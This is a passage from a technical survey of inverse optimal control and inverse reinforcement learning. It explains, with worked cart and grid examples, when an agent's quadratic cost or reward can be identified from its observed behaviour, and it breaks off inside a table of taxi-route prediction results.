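whenever r1 is positive and at most 9·r2, the condition that keeps the state cost from going negative. So the agent may find the first input nine times as expensive as the second, or a thousand times cheaper.

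Watching the agent go somewhere other than the target would settle the ratio in this example. Jean and Maslovskaya (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control Problem*, studied linear-quadratic problems over a finite time and found that, within a standard class of costs, the answer is either unique or has a special structure. Jean and Maslovskaya (2024), in *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case*, extended the analysis to dynamics and costs that change over time. Their observer sees the best path between every pair of start and end points, for every travel time. With constant coefficients each such path has the form

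x(t) = exp(A₊t)·y₊ + exp(A₋t)·y₋

The first part decays, and A₊ = A - BK is its closed-loop matrix. The second part grows, and on a long trip it carries the system away from the rest point to its destination. In the example with two inputs, A₋ depends on the ratio of r1 to r2, so trips away from the target give the observer information that the regulator's gain doesn't contain.

To identify what is unique, Jean and Maslovskaya first replace each cost by a canonical one, (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), and fix the scale by requiring R to have determinant 1. The canonical cost leaves out everything that adds up to a fixed amount, which makes it useful here even though it looked like a cheat in the discussion of cross terms. All the costs in the cart's family have the same canonical cost, (u + x1 + 2·x2)², whatever the value of c.

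They prove that two different canonical costs explain the same paths exactly when the problem has a product structure, meaning that in suitable coordinates the states and inputs split into independent subsystems and the cost is a sum with one term for each. For example, if someone pushes two separate carts, multiplying the cost of the second cart by seven does not change how either cart moves, so watching the carts cannot show which one the pusher cares about more. A system with one input cannot split in this way, so its canonical cost is always unique.

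For constant coefficients, Jean and Maslovskaya also show that uniqueness is generic, so product structures are exceptional. Engineers deliberately design systems with this structure, though. Town and colleagues give the example of aerospace vehicles, whose linearised dynamics separate into longitudinal and lateral motion. The split can also be hard to see, as with two equal masses joined by a spring. The masses pull on each other, but their average position and the gap between them evolve independently. If the agent puts equal weights on the two masses, even knowing the optimal paths between all pairs of points isn't enough to determine how heavily it penalises errors in the average relative to errors in the gap.

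### Fixing some weights in advance

How much knowing R helps depends on the inputs. For the puck with two inputs and two state variables, knowing R determines Q completely, but for the cart it fixes only the scale and leaves c undetermined.

Many observers assume instead that Q is diagonal, with no products of different state variables. For the cart this forces c = 0 and leaves a single cost up to scale. The assumption sounds modest, but it depends on the coordinates. Suppose the observer describes the cart by its velocity and by x1 + x2, the place it would reach in one unit of time at its present speed. A diagonal cost in these variables is

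(x1 + x2)² + x2² + u²

which is the member of the family with c = 1. Both observers have made the simplest choice in their own coordinates, and they disagree about what the pusher would do in the leaking system. The assumption is only as good as the observer's reason for thinking that the agent cares about these particular variables separately. It also doesn't help with two separate carts, whose costs can both be diagonal at any relative scale.

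### What a deadline adds

So far the pusher has had unlimited time. Now let the run stop at a fixed time T, with a charge x(T)ᵀF·x(T) for where the cart is at that moment. The best controller is still linear, but its gain changes as the deadline approaches:

K(t) = R⁻¹BᵀP(t)

-Ṗ = AᵀP + PA - PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q, with P(T) = F

P plays the role of S, and one computes it backwards from the deadline.

If the observer knows that there is no final charge, F = 0, they can infer c from how the pusher behaves near the deadline. The charges 2c·x1·x2 add up to c·x1(T)² - c·x1(0)², and the pusher can influence x1(T). A positive c therefore acts as a penalty for ending far from the mark, and a negative c as a reward. When a short time τ remains, the gain on position is about c·τ + τ²/2. With τ = 0.1 this is 0.10 for c = 1, 0.005 for c = 0 and -0.09 for c = -1, so the pusher with c = -1 pushes away from the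 mark. Long before the deadline, all three have gains very close to (1, 2), so an observer who films only the beginning of a long run learns almost nothing about c.

In discrete time, each step of the run adds a condition on the state cost Q. Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, take R to be the identity matrix and F to be zero, and assume that the system is controllable and A is invertible. Suppose two state costs differ by ΔQ but produce the same gains throughout. Just before the end, the value matrix is Q, so equal gains require BᵀΔQ = 0. Equal gains one step earlier require BᵀAᵀΔQ = 0, the step before that requires Bᵀ(Aᵀ)²ΔQ = 0, and so on. Because the system is controllable, n such conditions together force ΔQ = 0. Q is therefore unique if the run has at least n + 2 time points, which means four for the cart.

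All this relies on knowing F. If the pusher's cost also includes a term f11·x1(T)² for the final position, c adds to f11, and the observer can learn only the sum f11 + c. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, prove more generally that whenever there are fewer inputs than state variables and Q is positive definite, a different pair of Q and F gives the same behaviour with the same R. A finite horizon therefore removes the ambiguity only if the observer also knows something that determines the terminal cost.

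Cao and colleagues work out what the observer can reconstruct from the complete time-varying gain, depending on what is known beforehand:

- With Q and F known, the observer can compute P(t) without knowing R, because PBR⁻¹BᵀP equals PBK and the equation for P becomes linear. R then follows from BᵀP = RK. It is unique exactly when the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the run, so that no input's gain is a fixed combination of the others'.
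- With only F known, the moment of the deadline can be enough, since there RK(T) = BᵀF. This determines R if FB has rank m. For the cart, R is the final charge on squared speed divided by the final gain on speed.
- With R and F known, Q is unique if the system is controllable, and the same holds for F if R and Q are known.
- With only R known, they give sufficient conditions under which Q and F are both unique.

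The observer can recover each part of the cost in at least one of the cases listed, but never starts from the gain alone. Yu and Ni's result implies that the conditions in the last case cannot hold for the cart if its Q is positive definite.

Without controllability, an agent's behaviour may not determine its cost. Suppose the state includes a second cart that nobody can push. However much the agent cares about the cart, its actions do not depend on it, so they do not reveal how heavily its cost weights the cart. Earlier work had excluded such cases by assumption. Cao and colleagues show that if Q is positive definite, controllability is necessary for uniqueness as well as sufficient. If Q is only nonnegative, requiring the alternatives to be nonnegative too can sometimes rule them out, even without controllability.

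### When the dynamics are unknown too

Until now the observer has known A and B. Suppose that this observer has only the film and a record of the forces, and doesn't know the cart's mass or what else acts on it. The pusher applies u = -x1 - 2·x2, and the cart accelerates at the same rate, -x1 - 2·x2. A free cart of mass 1 would behave like this. So would a cart of mass 2 attached to a spring and a damper that always happen to pull exactly as hard as the pusher:

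2·ẋ2 = u - x1 - 2·x2

Because the pusher's force is always the same function of the state, the observer can't separate its effect from that of a spring and a damper. This mistake also makes the inferred cost wrong. For the heavier cart, the diagonal cost that explains the gains is 3·x1² + 8·x2² + u² instead of x1² + 2·x2² + u², so the observer would conclude that the pusher's dislike of distance, relative to effort, is three times as strong as it really is, and its dislike of speed four times.

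Yu and Ni (August 2026) avoid this problem by using a deadline. Their observer records the states and inputs of several runs from different starting points. They assume that F = αQ with a known number α, and they fix the scale by setting the trace of R, the sum of its diagonal entries, to m. The observer then recovers the gain, the dynamics and the cost in turn. For each stage, Yu and Ni define an index that measures how informative the data are.

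The columns of the matrix X(t) are the states of all the runs at time t, and the columns of U(t) are the corresponding inputs. Since U(t) = -K(t)X(t), the observer can solve for the gain K(t) if the columns of X(t) span the state space. The index for the gain, c_X, is the smallest eigenvalue of X(t)X(t)ᵀ, taken at the time when it is lowest. Without noise, c_X is positive whenever the starting points span the state space.

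Once the observer knows the gain K(t), it also determines the closed-loop matrix A_c(t) = A - BK(t) from the motion. The deadline makes K(t) vary while A and B stay constant. Subtracting the time averages removes A and leaves ΔA_c = -B·ΔK, from which the observer finds B and then A. This works when the index c_AB, the smallest eigenvalue of the integral of ΔK·ΔKᵀ over the run, is positive. Any change in the gain is enough if there is one input, but with several the gain has to vary in every input direction.

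Yu and Ni change the cost matrices Q and R by a unit amount, keeping the trace of R fixed, and measure the resulting error in the equation BᵀP = RK over the run. c_QRH is the smallest error that any such change produces. If it is zero, some change in the cost has no effect on behaviour.

They prove that if the starting points span the state space and both c_AB and c_QRH are positive, noise-free data determine A, B, Q, R and F uniquely within the assumed class. If Q is positive definite, uniqueness requires c_QRH to be positive.

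A deadline doesn't guarantee that these conditions hold. If the pusher has c = 1 and a final charge equal to the running charge on the state (α = 1), the final charge happens to equal this pusher's value function for unlimited time, since both are x1² + 2·x1·x2 + 2·x2². The gain then stays at (1, 2) until the end, c_AB is zero, and the observer cannot separate A from B by this method.

The last stage fails for two separate carts, because raising the cost of one and lowering that of the other changes no gain, which makes c_QRH zero. The relative weight of two coordinates is also undetermined when the agent sets their velocities independently, even though this system has as many inputs as state variables. Yu and Ni remark that only the overall scale of the cost can remain undetermined when the number of inputs equals the number of state variables, which overlooks systems that split into independent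 parts. The theorem is unaffected, since it requires c_QRH to be positive.

Yu and Ni also bound the estimation error when the measurements are noisy, and the bounds grow rapidly as any of the indices approaches zero. In a noise-free test with four state variables and two inputs, they shortened the time between samples from 0.02 to 0.0025 seconds. The error in the dynamics (the sum of the relative errors of A and B) fell from 3.1% to 0.3%, and the error in the cost fell from 6.4% to 0.6%.

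They then added noise with a thousandth of the signal's power to runs of the two masses on springs. With 30 runs, the median errors were 4.5% for the dynamics and 6.4% for the cost, and with 1,000 runs both fell to about 1.6%. For the chain of six masses, the cost error fell from 11% to 2.4%. In these noisy tests, the estimator assumed that Q and R were diagonal and used the trace of Q as well as that of R. For the two masses, this reduced the number of unknowns in the cost from twelve to four.

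## Estimating the cost and value function from recorded states and inputs

The observer needs the agent's gain to solve the equations for Q, R and S, but can't read it directly from a recording. A camera might capture only the cart's position, with some blur, while a sensor logs the pusher's force. The observer has to work out the velocity, the gain, the cost and the value function from these measurements. Self and colleagues estimate all four at once, while the agent is still moving. Other methods estimate the gain first and then search for a cost that fits it.

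### Two equations from every moment

Self and colleagues assume that the observer knows A and B and that the agent's cost is quadratic without cross terms. They write the value function, the state cost and the input cost as weighted sums of known functions. For the cart these are

V = s11·x1² + s12·2·x1·x2 + s22·x2²

state cost = q11·x1² + q12·2·x1·x2 + q22·x2²

input cost = r·u²

Only the weights are unknown, and the observer can test a guess at them against any recorded state and force. By the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the value must fall exactly as fast as cost accumulates. The sum of the two rates, with the guessed weights and the recorded state and force put in, is the inverse Bellman error:

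δ = 2·s11·x1·x2 + s12·(2·x2² + 2·x1·u) + 2·s22·x2·u + q11·x1² + 2·q12·x1·x2 + q22·x2² + r·u²

The recorded force must also be the best one, so the slope of this expression with respect to u must be zero. That slope is the control residual:

Δ = 2·s12·x1 + 2·s22·x2 + 2·r·u

Both errors are zero when the weights are correct. The errors contain squares and products of the states and forces, but they are linear in the weights, so each recorded moment gives two linear equations for the weights. We set r = 1 to fix the scale of the weights.

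Suppose the cart starts at rest one unit from the mark and the pusher uses the gains (1, 2). The first moment, with state (1, 0) and force -1, gives s12 = 1 and q11 = 1. After one unit of time the state is proportional to (2, -1) and the force is zero, which gives s22 = 2 and

q22 = 4·(s11 + q12) - 6

After two units the state is proportional to (3, -2), and the inverse Bellman error gives

q22 = 3·(s11 + q12) - 4

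So q22 = 2 and s11 + q12 = 2. Further moments can't separate s11 from q12, because both weights multiply the same function, 2·x1·x2, in every inverse Bellman error, and neither appears in the control residual. Any film of this cart can therefore determine only their sum, which is why c stayed free in the family of equivalent costs.

### The weights as extra states

Control engineers use a state estimator to find the velocity from a film that shows only positions. The estimator simulates the cart under the recorded forces and compares the simulated position with the filmed one. It then corrects the simulated position and velocity, each in proportion to the difference. If the proportions are well chosen, the errors in both shrink exponentially.

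Self and colleagues add the unknown weights to the simulated state. The weights are constants, so the simulated dynamics leave them alone and only the corrections change them. The two equations serve as additional measurements. Let W be the list of weights, g the matrix of their coefficients at the current moment, and b the known terms, here -r·u² and -2·r·u. The equations then read gW = b, and the estimator updates its guess by

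rate of change of W = γ·gᵀG·(b - gW)

where G is a positive definite matrix that the observer chooses and γ is a factor that keeps the steps small when g is large. A weight moves fastest when the equations are badly violated and its own coefficient is large.

One reason to set up the problem this way is that the observer can then handle noise by using a Kalman filter to choose the strength of the corrections. A Kalman filter is the standard method of weighing a prediction against a noisy measurement. Self and colleagues test this approach but do not prove that it works.

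### Excitation

Even a long recording can contain too little information to identify the gains. If the cart starts one unit from the mark and is already moving towards it at speed 1, the gains (1, 2) keep its speed equal to its distance from the mark throughout. Every recorded state is then a multiple of (1, -1), and the control residual shows only that the second gain is the first plus 1. Pushers with gains (0.5, 1.5) or (3, 4) would have produced the same recording.

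A cart that starts from rest, by contrast, moves in enough directions, but only briefly. After ten units of time it is 0.0005 units from the mark, and the terms in the equations are almost zero, because a good controller removes the motion from which the observer learns.

The formal requirement is persistent excitation. It demands a window length T and a positive number α such that, from every time t onwards,

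∫ gᵀg dτ ≥ α·I

where the integral runs from t to t + T, I is the identity matrix, and the inequality means that the difference is a nonnegative matrix. In every window, in other words, the equations must determine all the weights with some margin. Under this condition, Self and colleagues prove that the errors in the weights go to zero if the measurements are free of noise.

A regulator without an outside disturbance never meets the condition, so in the simulations the agent's input includes an added signal that the observer knows, a sum of four sine and cosine waves with amplitudes of up to 36. The method is therefore limited to cases where someone can disturb the system in a known way while the agent goes on responding as before.

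Self and colleagues reduce the dependence on constant excitation by storing equations from several past moments, chosen so that together they determine all the weights. Their version moves W towards the least-squares solution of these equations. The early equations come from poor estimates of the state, so it regularly replaces them with newer ones. If the excitation stops, the errors stay bounded, whereas the version without memory has no such guarantee and could become unstable. In a noise-free test with four state variables, the version without memory also took much longer to converge.

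To test the effect of noise, they simulated an unstable system with two state variables and one input. The estimator received noisy measurements of the first variable and of the input. The table gives the sum of the relative errors of five weights after the estimates had settled, averaged over 50 runs.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Earlier method of the same group | Stored data | Stored data with Kalman filter |
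|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 5.52 | 1.47 | 1.41 |

The stored-data estimates are off by an average of almost 30% per weight at the highest noise level and 3 to 5% at the lowest.

The five weights were the three of the value function and the two on the diagonal of Q. The agent's true Q was diagonal, and the estimator assumed this. With two state variables and one input, a general Q would have left one direction in the space of weights undetermined, however much the system was excited. For such a system, meeting the rank condition on the stored equations therefore requires an assumption about the cost as well as rich enough data, although Self and colleagues present it as a matter of data richness.

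### When many costs fit the data

Town and colleagues start from this gap. The stored-data version has to invert the matrix ΣᵀΣ, where Σ holds the coefficients of all the stored equations, and the inverse doesn't exist when several costs fit. Their change is small. They drop the inverse and use

rate of change of W = GΣᵀ·(b - ΣW)

where b now holds the known terms of all the stored equations. This stops only when no change in the weights can reduce the error any further. If some set of weights satisfies every equation, the error goes to zero, and the estimator has found such a set.

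The set the estimator finds depends on the initial guess. On the cart, s11 and q12 have the same coefficient in every equation. If G is a multiple of the identity, every correction changes both by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. If all weights start at zero, both end at 1. The estimator then reports the cost with c = 1, when the true c is 0, and assigns a value of 1 to a cart at rest one unit from the mark, when the true value is 2. The update also doesn't keep Q nonnegative. If s11 started at 0 and q12 at 2, the estimator would report a state cost of x1² + 4·x1·x2 + 2·x2², which is negative at (1, -1).

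Town and colleagues prove convergence to an equivalent cost under three conditions on the stored data:

- The stored states must span the state space. Only one gain then fits the recorded inputs.
- The products xxᵀ of the stored states must span all symmetric matrices. The Riccati equation then holds in full, where otherwise it might hold only along the states on record. For the cart, three states are enough if no two are proportional, like the three moments used above.
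- At least one set of weights must satisfy all the stored equations exactly.

The estimated R must also be invertible. The observer can check all three conditions during the run. If the agent is optimal and the states are exact, invertibility is guaranteed, but with estimated states the condition may fail at first. The theorem for estimated states therefore guarantees a cost within a chosen tolerance of an equivalent cost, provided that the excitation lasts long enough for good state estimates to replace the poor ones.

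The simulated system has three state variables and three inputs, and a change of coordinates splits it into independent subsystems. An added signal of 20 sine waves provided the excitation. The error in the gain shrank towards zero, while Q and R converged to values different from the agent's. The data met the conditions only towards the end of the run, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ridge regression, which fits all the data at once and penalises large weights, failed to find an equivalent cost.

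Town and colleagues then changed one entry of A from -0.2 to 1, which destroyed the product structure. After this change, the estimator recovered the agent's true cost. They attribute this to the problem having a unique solution, but the solution is unique only because they also took R to be diagonal, as their count of 14 unknowns implies. With as many independent inputs as state variables, a general R would leave two degrees of freedom even after fixing the scale.

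They also tested noisy measurements, which the theory does not cover. Across 50 runs at each of three noise levels, a Kalman filter reduced the error in the gain.

### Estimating the gain first

If the observer has recorded all the states and inputs without noise, the gain is a matter of ordinary regression. With the recorded states as the columns of X and the inputs as those of U, least squares gives

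K = -UXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

The states must again span the state space. Nguyen and Dao begin in this way for systems in discrete time, and estimate the closed-loop matrix F = A - BK by the same method. They then choose R and look for matrices P (the discrete-time counterpart of S) and Q that satisfy

(R + BᵀPB)·K = BᵀPA

P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF

The first equation requires the controller to be optimal, and the second requires the value of a state to equal this step's cost plus the value of the next state. Both are linear in P and Q, so requiring Q to be nonnegative and P to be positive definite turns the search into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves without getting stuck in local minima. Unlike the estimators discussed so far, this method can't return a Q that rewards the agent for being in some states.

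An error in the estimated gain can make the equations unsolvable, because the estimate may not be optimal for any nonnegative Q. Nguyen and Dao therefore relax the problem and look for the P that comes closest to reproducing the estimated gain among those that correspond to an acceptable cost.

In a further step, the observer no longer needs A and B. The value of the next state is a quadratic function of the current state and input, and the observer can fit its coefficients to data from a system it controls. With n state variables and m inputs, the function has (n + m)(n + m + 1)/2 coefficients, or 10 in the test case. The observer must vary the input to its own system enough to distinguish all the coefficients, but it no longer has to disturb the agent.

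The test case is a power system model with one input and three state variables: the deviations in valve position, mechanical power and frequency. The agent's gain is (0.869, 0.807, 1.395). Given the exact gain, the programs that use A and B reproduced it to within 10⁻¹⁵. Errors of 0.1 and 0.5 in the supplied gain led to errors of 0.15 and 0.63 in the result. With an error of 2.5, more than the size of the gain itself, the programs with exact constraints had no solution and the relaxed one was off by 3.02. An earlier iterative method had an error of 0.74 even with the exact gain.

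For the program without A and B, Nguyen and Dao report much smaller errors, including 0.000017 when the supplied gain was off by 0.5. This figure may be the distance from the supplied gain. It can hardly be the distance from the agent's true gain, because the supplied gain is the only quantity in the program that depends on the agent, and the program therefore cannot correct an error in it.

They give no errors for the cost. With three state variables and one input, Q can still vary in three directions even when R is known, so the distance between the recovered Q and the agent's would be a poor measure of the method's quality. Which of the equivalent costs the program returns depends on the R the observer chooses and the solution the solver finds.

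Nguyen and Dao also consider an observer whose system differs from the agent's but should behave the same way. The gain that achieves this has to compensate for the difference between the systems and may not be optimal for any cost without a cross term, so they add one. In their test, the resulting controller's gain was within 0.0000016 of the required gain, compared with an error of 10.8 for the earlier method. The close fit was to be expected, because every stabilising gain is optimal for some cost with a cross term. The recovered cost therefore describes the difference between the two systems as much as the agent.

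They then looked for a single cost that works across many randomly perturbed systems. Controllers derived from this cost produced less variable trajectories than those derived from the agent's true cost at all three levels of perturbation, although their average deviation was slightly larger at the lowest level. The agent's true cost is therefore not necessarily the best one to use for imitation.

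### Alternating between policy and cost

Another group of methods reaches an equivalent cost by repeated correction. Sun and Jia (2024), in *Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation for the stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control*, treat systems with random disturbances that grow with the state and the input. The observer estimates the agent's gain K by least squares, chooses R and a small initial Q, and repeats three steps:

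1. Compute the value matrix P that the agent's controller would have under the current cost.
2. Find the controller K′ that is best if P gives the value of future states.
3. Change Q so that K′ is optimal with the value matrix P.

Without random disturbances, the last step amounts to

new Q = Q + (K - K′)ᵀR(K - K′)

The cost therefore grows as long as the two controllers differ, and stops changing when they match. Sun and Jia prove that the sequence converges if the initial Q is small enough, and that every intermediate controller stabilises the system.

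For the cart, with the correct R = 1 and an initial Q of 0.2 times the identity, the first controller has gains (0.6, 1.35). After ten updates the gains are about (0.88, 1.82). Progress slows because each correction is proportional to the square of the remaining error, and getting within 0.01 of the true gains takes about 300 updates. Both gains approach their true values from below, so every update also adds to the weight on x1·x2. The iteration ends near c = 1.2, where the value of a cart at rest one unit from the mark is 0.8 instead of 2.

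The same thing happened in Sun and Jia's own example, which has two state variables and one input:

| | Agent | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (for u = -Kx) | (1.828, 3.465) | (1.824, 3.456) |
| Q | [5 0; 0 5] | [1.20 2.31; 2.31 5.16] |
| Value matrix | [0.89 0.05; 0.05 2.19] | [0.38 0.69; 0.69 1.40] |

The observer chose the correct R and recovered a gain within 0.01 of the agent's. But at the simulation's initial state, (10, -10), the recovered value function gives a total cost of 41, while the agent expects 298.

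This method can also work without knowledge of A and B. The observer runs its own copy of the system under any stabilising controller with added noise, and records how the states change over short intervals. With two state variables and one input, the observer needs at least six intervals to find the unknowns in each round, and can reuse the same recordings in every round. But the equations contain expected values, which in practice the observer must approximate by averaging.

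*Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to systems with sudden shocks at random times, such as cyberattacks or credit defaults. Its two algorithms take the agent's gain as given and return a state cost equivalent to the agent's for the chosen R. One algorithm, like Sun and Jia's, uses recordings of the observer's own system. The other uses recordings of the agent, but its derivation has a gap. The central equation assumes that the agent's input is exactly what its controller prescribes. However, the data determine the unknowns only if a probing signal is added to that input, which introduces terms the equation omits.

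### Noise that does not average out

All the methods that start from least squares rely on accurate measurements of the state. Random disturbances to the system itself do little harm, since the agent responds to the disturbed state and the relation u = -Kx still holds. Errors in measuring the state are worse, because they don't average out. If the observer records x + v, where v is independent noise, the least-squares gain tends to

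KΣx(Σx + Σv)⁻¹

as the recording gets longer, where Σx and Σv are the covariance matrices of the state and the noise. Suppose the cart's position and velocity vary independently with variance 1, and each measurement has noise of variance 0.1. The estimated gains then approach (0.91, 1.82) instead of (1, 2). The implied weight on squared speed, k2² - 2·k1, comes out at 1.49 instead of 2, and no amount of film will correct it.

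An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero in probability as the data grow without limit. Least squares with noisy states is not consistent, and neither are many methods for nonlinear systems, which choose the weights that least violate the conditions every optimal trajectory satisfies. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq proved this about such methods in 2018, as Zhang and Ringh (2023) point out in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*. This can happen because the inverse Bellman error contains squares of measured quantities, and the square of a noisy measurement is on average too large by the variance of the noise. An observer could instead compare the observed trajectories with those predicted from each candidate cost, but that requires solving the forward problem for every candidate, and the search may end in a local minimum.

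For linear systems, Zhang and Ringh avoid both problems. Their agent minimises the average cost per step over an endless run with random disturbances. The observer knows A and B, takes R to be the identity matrix, and records noisy states from many runs, but doesn't need to record the inputs. Their estimator is a convex optimisation problem whose size doesn't grow with the amount of data. It searches over costs directly, which makes use of the fact that the gain comes from an optimal controller. A separate regression ignores this fact. They prove that the optimal gain for the estimated cost is a consistent estimate of the agent's gain, and illustrate this on a simulated rehabilitation robotics problem.

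They make no such claim for the cost, because the data can't support it. Each measurement is the sum of the initial state and all past disturbances, carried forward by the closed-loop matrix F = A - BK, plus measurement noise:

y(t) = F^(t-1)·x(1) + Σ F^(t-1-k)·w(k) + v(t)

Here w(k) is the disturbance at step k, and the sum runs over all steps before t. The cost enters only through F. Two costs that lead to the same F therefore give every possible recording the same probability, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more recordings. If the columns of B are linearly independent, different gains give different F, so the gain doesn't have this problem.

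Zhang and Ringh's example is a cart in discrete time. At each step the velocity changes by u, and the position p changes by the old velocity v. One agent pays only for distance, p², besides effort. Another pays

p² + α·(v² + 2·p·v)

for some α between 0 and 1. Since the next position is p + v, the extra charge is α times the change in squared position. Like the term with c, it doesn't change which controller is best, so the two agents behave identically.

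Suppose the observer of the original cart has enough film to know both gains to within 0.01. With R = 1, the weight on squared distance is 1 to within about 0.02, and the weight on squared speed is 2 to within about 0.06. Filming longer, with a consistent estimator, will narrow both ranges, but the weight c on the product can still be anything between -1.41 and 1.41, as it could before filming began.

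## Rewards that make an observed policy optimal in a Markov decision process

The cart's pusher can vary the force by any small amount, so the slope of the total cost with respect to the force must be zero at the optimum. This gives the observer equations that the objective must satisfy. An agent that picks from a short list of actions can't make small changes, so the observer learns only that each chosen action was at least as good as the others. This gives inequalities, which rule out fewer objectives than equations do.

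### One inequality for every action not taken

Suppose the reward r(s) depends only on the state, and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's complete policy π. The value of following π is then

V(s) = r(s) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, π(s))·V(s′)

This is the Bellman equation without the maximum, because the observer already knows which action the agent takes. It is linear, and its solution is V = (I - γP_π)⁻¹r, where each row of the matrix P_π holds the probabilities of the next states under π.

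Now let the agent deviate once, by taking action a in state s, and follow π from then on. It still collects r(s), so only the value of the next state changes. The deviation doesn't pay if

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s))·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

If no single deviation pays in any state, no series of deviations does either, and π is optimal. Putting in the solution for V gives Ng and Russell's condition, here in the matrix form used by Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

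(P_π - P_a)(I - γP_π)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every action a

The reward r is the only unknown to the observer in the optimality condition, which is linear in r. With d states and k actions, the condition gives d·(k - 1) inequalities, one for each action the agent didn't take in each state.

Suppose an agent on a track with two cells can move left or right, and moving against the wall leaves it where it is. The agent always chooses right, and γ = 0.9. Once it reaches cell 2 it stays there forever, so V(2) = 10·r(2) and V(1) = r(1) + 9·r(2). In both cells, right is optimal exactly when V(2) ≥ V(1), which reduces to r(2) ≥ r(1). The observer can therefore conclude only that the agent likes the right-hand cell at least as much as the left-hand one.

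### The zero reward

The solutions form a cone because any positive multiple of a solution is a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions. The tip of the cone is the reward that is zero everywhere. Like the zero cost for the cart, it makes every policy optimal in every environment.

More data can't remove this ambiguity. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may behave exactly as an agent with strong preferences would. A method that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some agents that do have preferences. So they require a correct answer only when the agent's true reward isn't constant.

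A constant reward makes every policy optimal, just as a zero reward does. An agent that moves back and forth between the two cells forever needs V(2) ≥ V(1) to leave cell 1 and V(1) ≥ V(2) to leave cell 2, which forces r(1) = r(2), so the only state rewards that explain this behaviour would also explain any other. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, normalise the rewards by requiring them to be nonnegative and add up to 1. This excludes zero but still allows the reward that is equal everywhere, and they warn that a solver may return it, depending on how it breaks ties.

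Adding a constant to every state's reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes what the agent does, in this environment or any other. Amin and Singh treat these changes as differences in units, like dollars and cents, and remove them by rescaling so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. For the agent that always goes right, the only non-constant reward left is (0, 1).

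With a third cell, that no longer works. If the agent again always goes right, the inequalities reduce to

r(3) ≥ r(2) and r(1) ≤ 0.1·r(2) + 0.9·r(3)

The rewards (0, 0.8, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1) both satisfy these conditions. In the second case the agent likes cell 1 much better than cell 2, but it crosses cell 2 to reach cell 3. The film is the same either way, so the observer can't tell which of the first two cells the agent prefers.

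### Picking the reward with the largest margin

Ng and Russell's own remedy, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, was to choose the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from its alternatives. In the version that Amin and Singh give, the observer maximises

Σ over s of [smallest margin in s] - λ·Σ |r(s)|

subject to the inequalities and to bounds on the rewards. The margin of an action not taken is the left side of its inequality minus the right side. The second term, with a weight λ that the observer chooses, favours rewards that are zero in most states. The whole problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

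On the three-cell track with rewards between -1 and 1, the objective is

3.8·r(3) - 1.8·r(2) - 2·r(1) - λ·(|r(1)| + |r(2)| + |r(3)|)

The answer depends on λ:

| λ | Chosen reward | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | (-1, -1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1.8 to 2 | (-1, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | none |

The observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which λ to use. If the true reward is (0.8, 0, 1), no λ leads to it, because the rule assumes that the agent's choices were as clear-cut as the bounds allow, and this agent's choice in cell 1 was between options of nearly equal value.

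In 2006 Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich extended the idea to maximum margin planning, which has difficulty when no reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens often, for instance when the agent makes mistakes or when the model leaves out something the agent can see.

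### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues began from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching features. Each path ζ has a list of feature counts f_ζ, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·f_ζ. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the agent's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the largest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In symbols, they maximise

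-Σ P(ζ)·log P(ζ) subject to Σ P(ζ)·f_ζ = f̃

where f̃ is the observed average. The reason for this choice is that any other distribution would favour some paths over others without support from the feature counts. When the dynamics are deterministic, the solution is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

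The weights that satisfy the constraint are also those that make the observed paths most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the observed paths, is

f̃ - Σ P(ζ)·f_ζ

or observed feature counts minus predicted ones. If the agent makes fewer left turns than the model predicts, the observer lowers the weight on left turns and predicts again.

Suppose a driver can take a route with one turn or a route with three, and takes the one-turn route on three trips out of four. The observed average is 1.5 turns. With a weight of zero, the model predicts an average of 2, so the slope is 1.5 - 2 = -0.5 and the weight has to fall. The predicted average matches the observed one at a weight of -0.55 per turn.

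Maximum entropy rules out the zero reward, which predicts that the driver takes both routes equally often. It does this by changing the behaviour model so that the agent need not be optimal, but its departures from optimality must follow the exponential formula. If the driver always took the route with one turn, the model would still predict more than one turn on average at every finite weight, so the estimated weight would diverge to minus infinity.

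Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They used a road network of more than 300,000 segments and 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. There were too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to compute the probability of each action, then forwards from the origin to compute the expected number of visits to each segment. On trips not used for fitting, they compared each model's predicted route with the driver's actual route.

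| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
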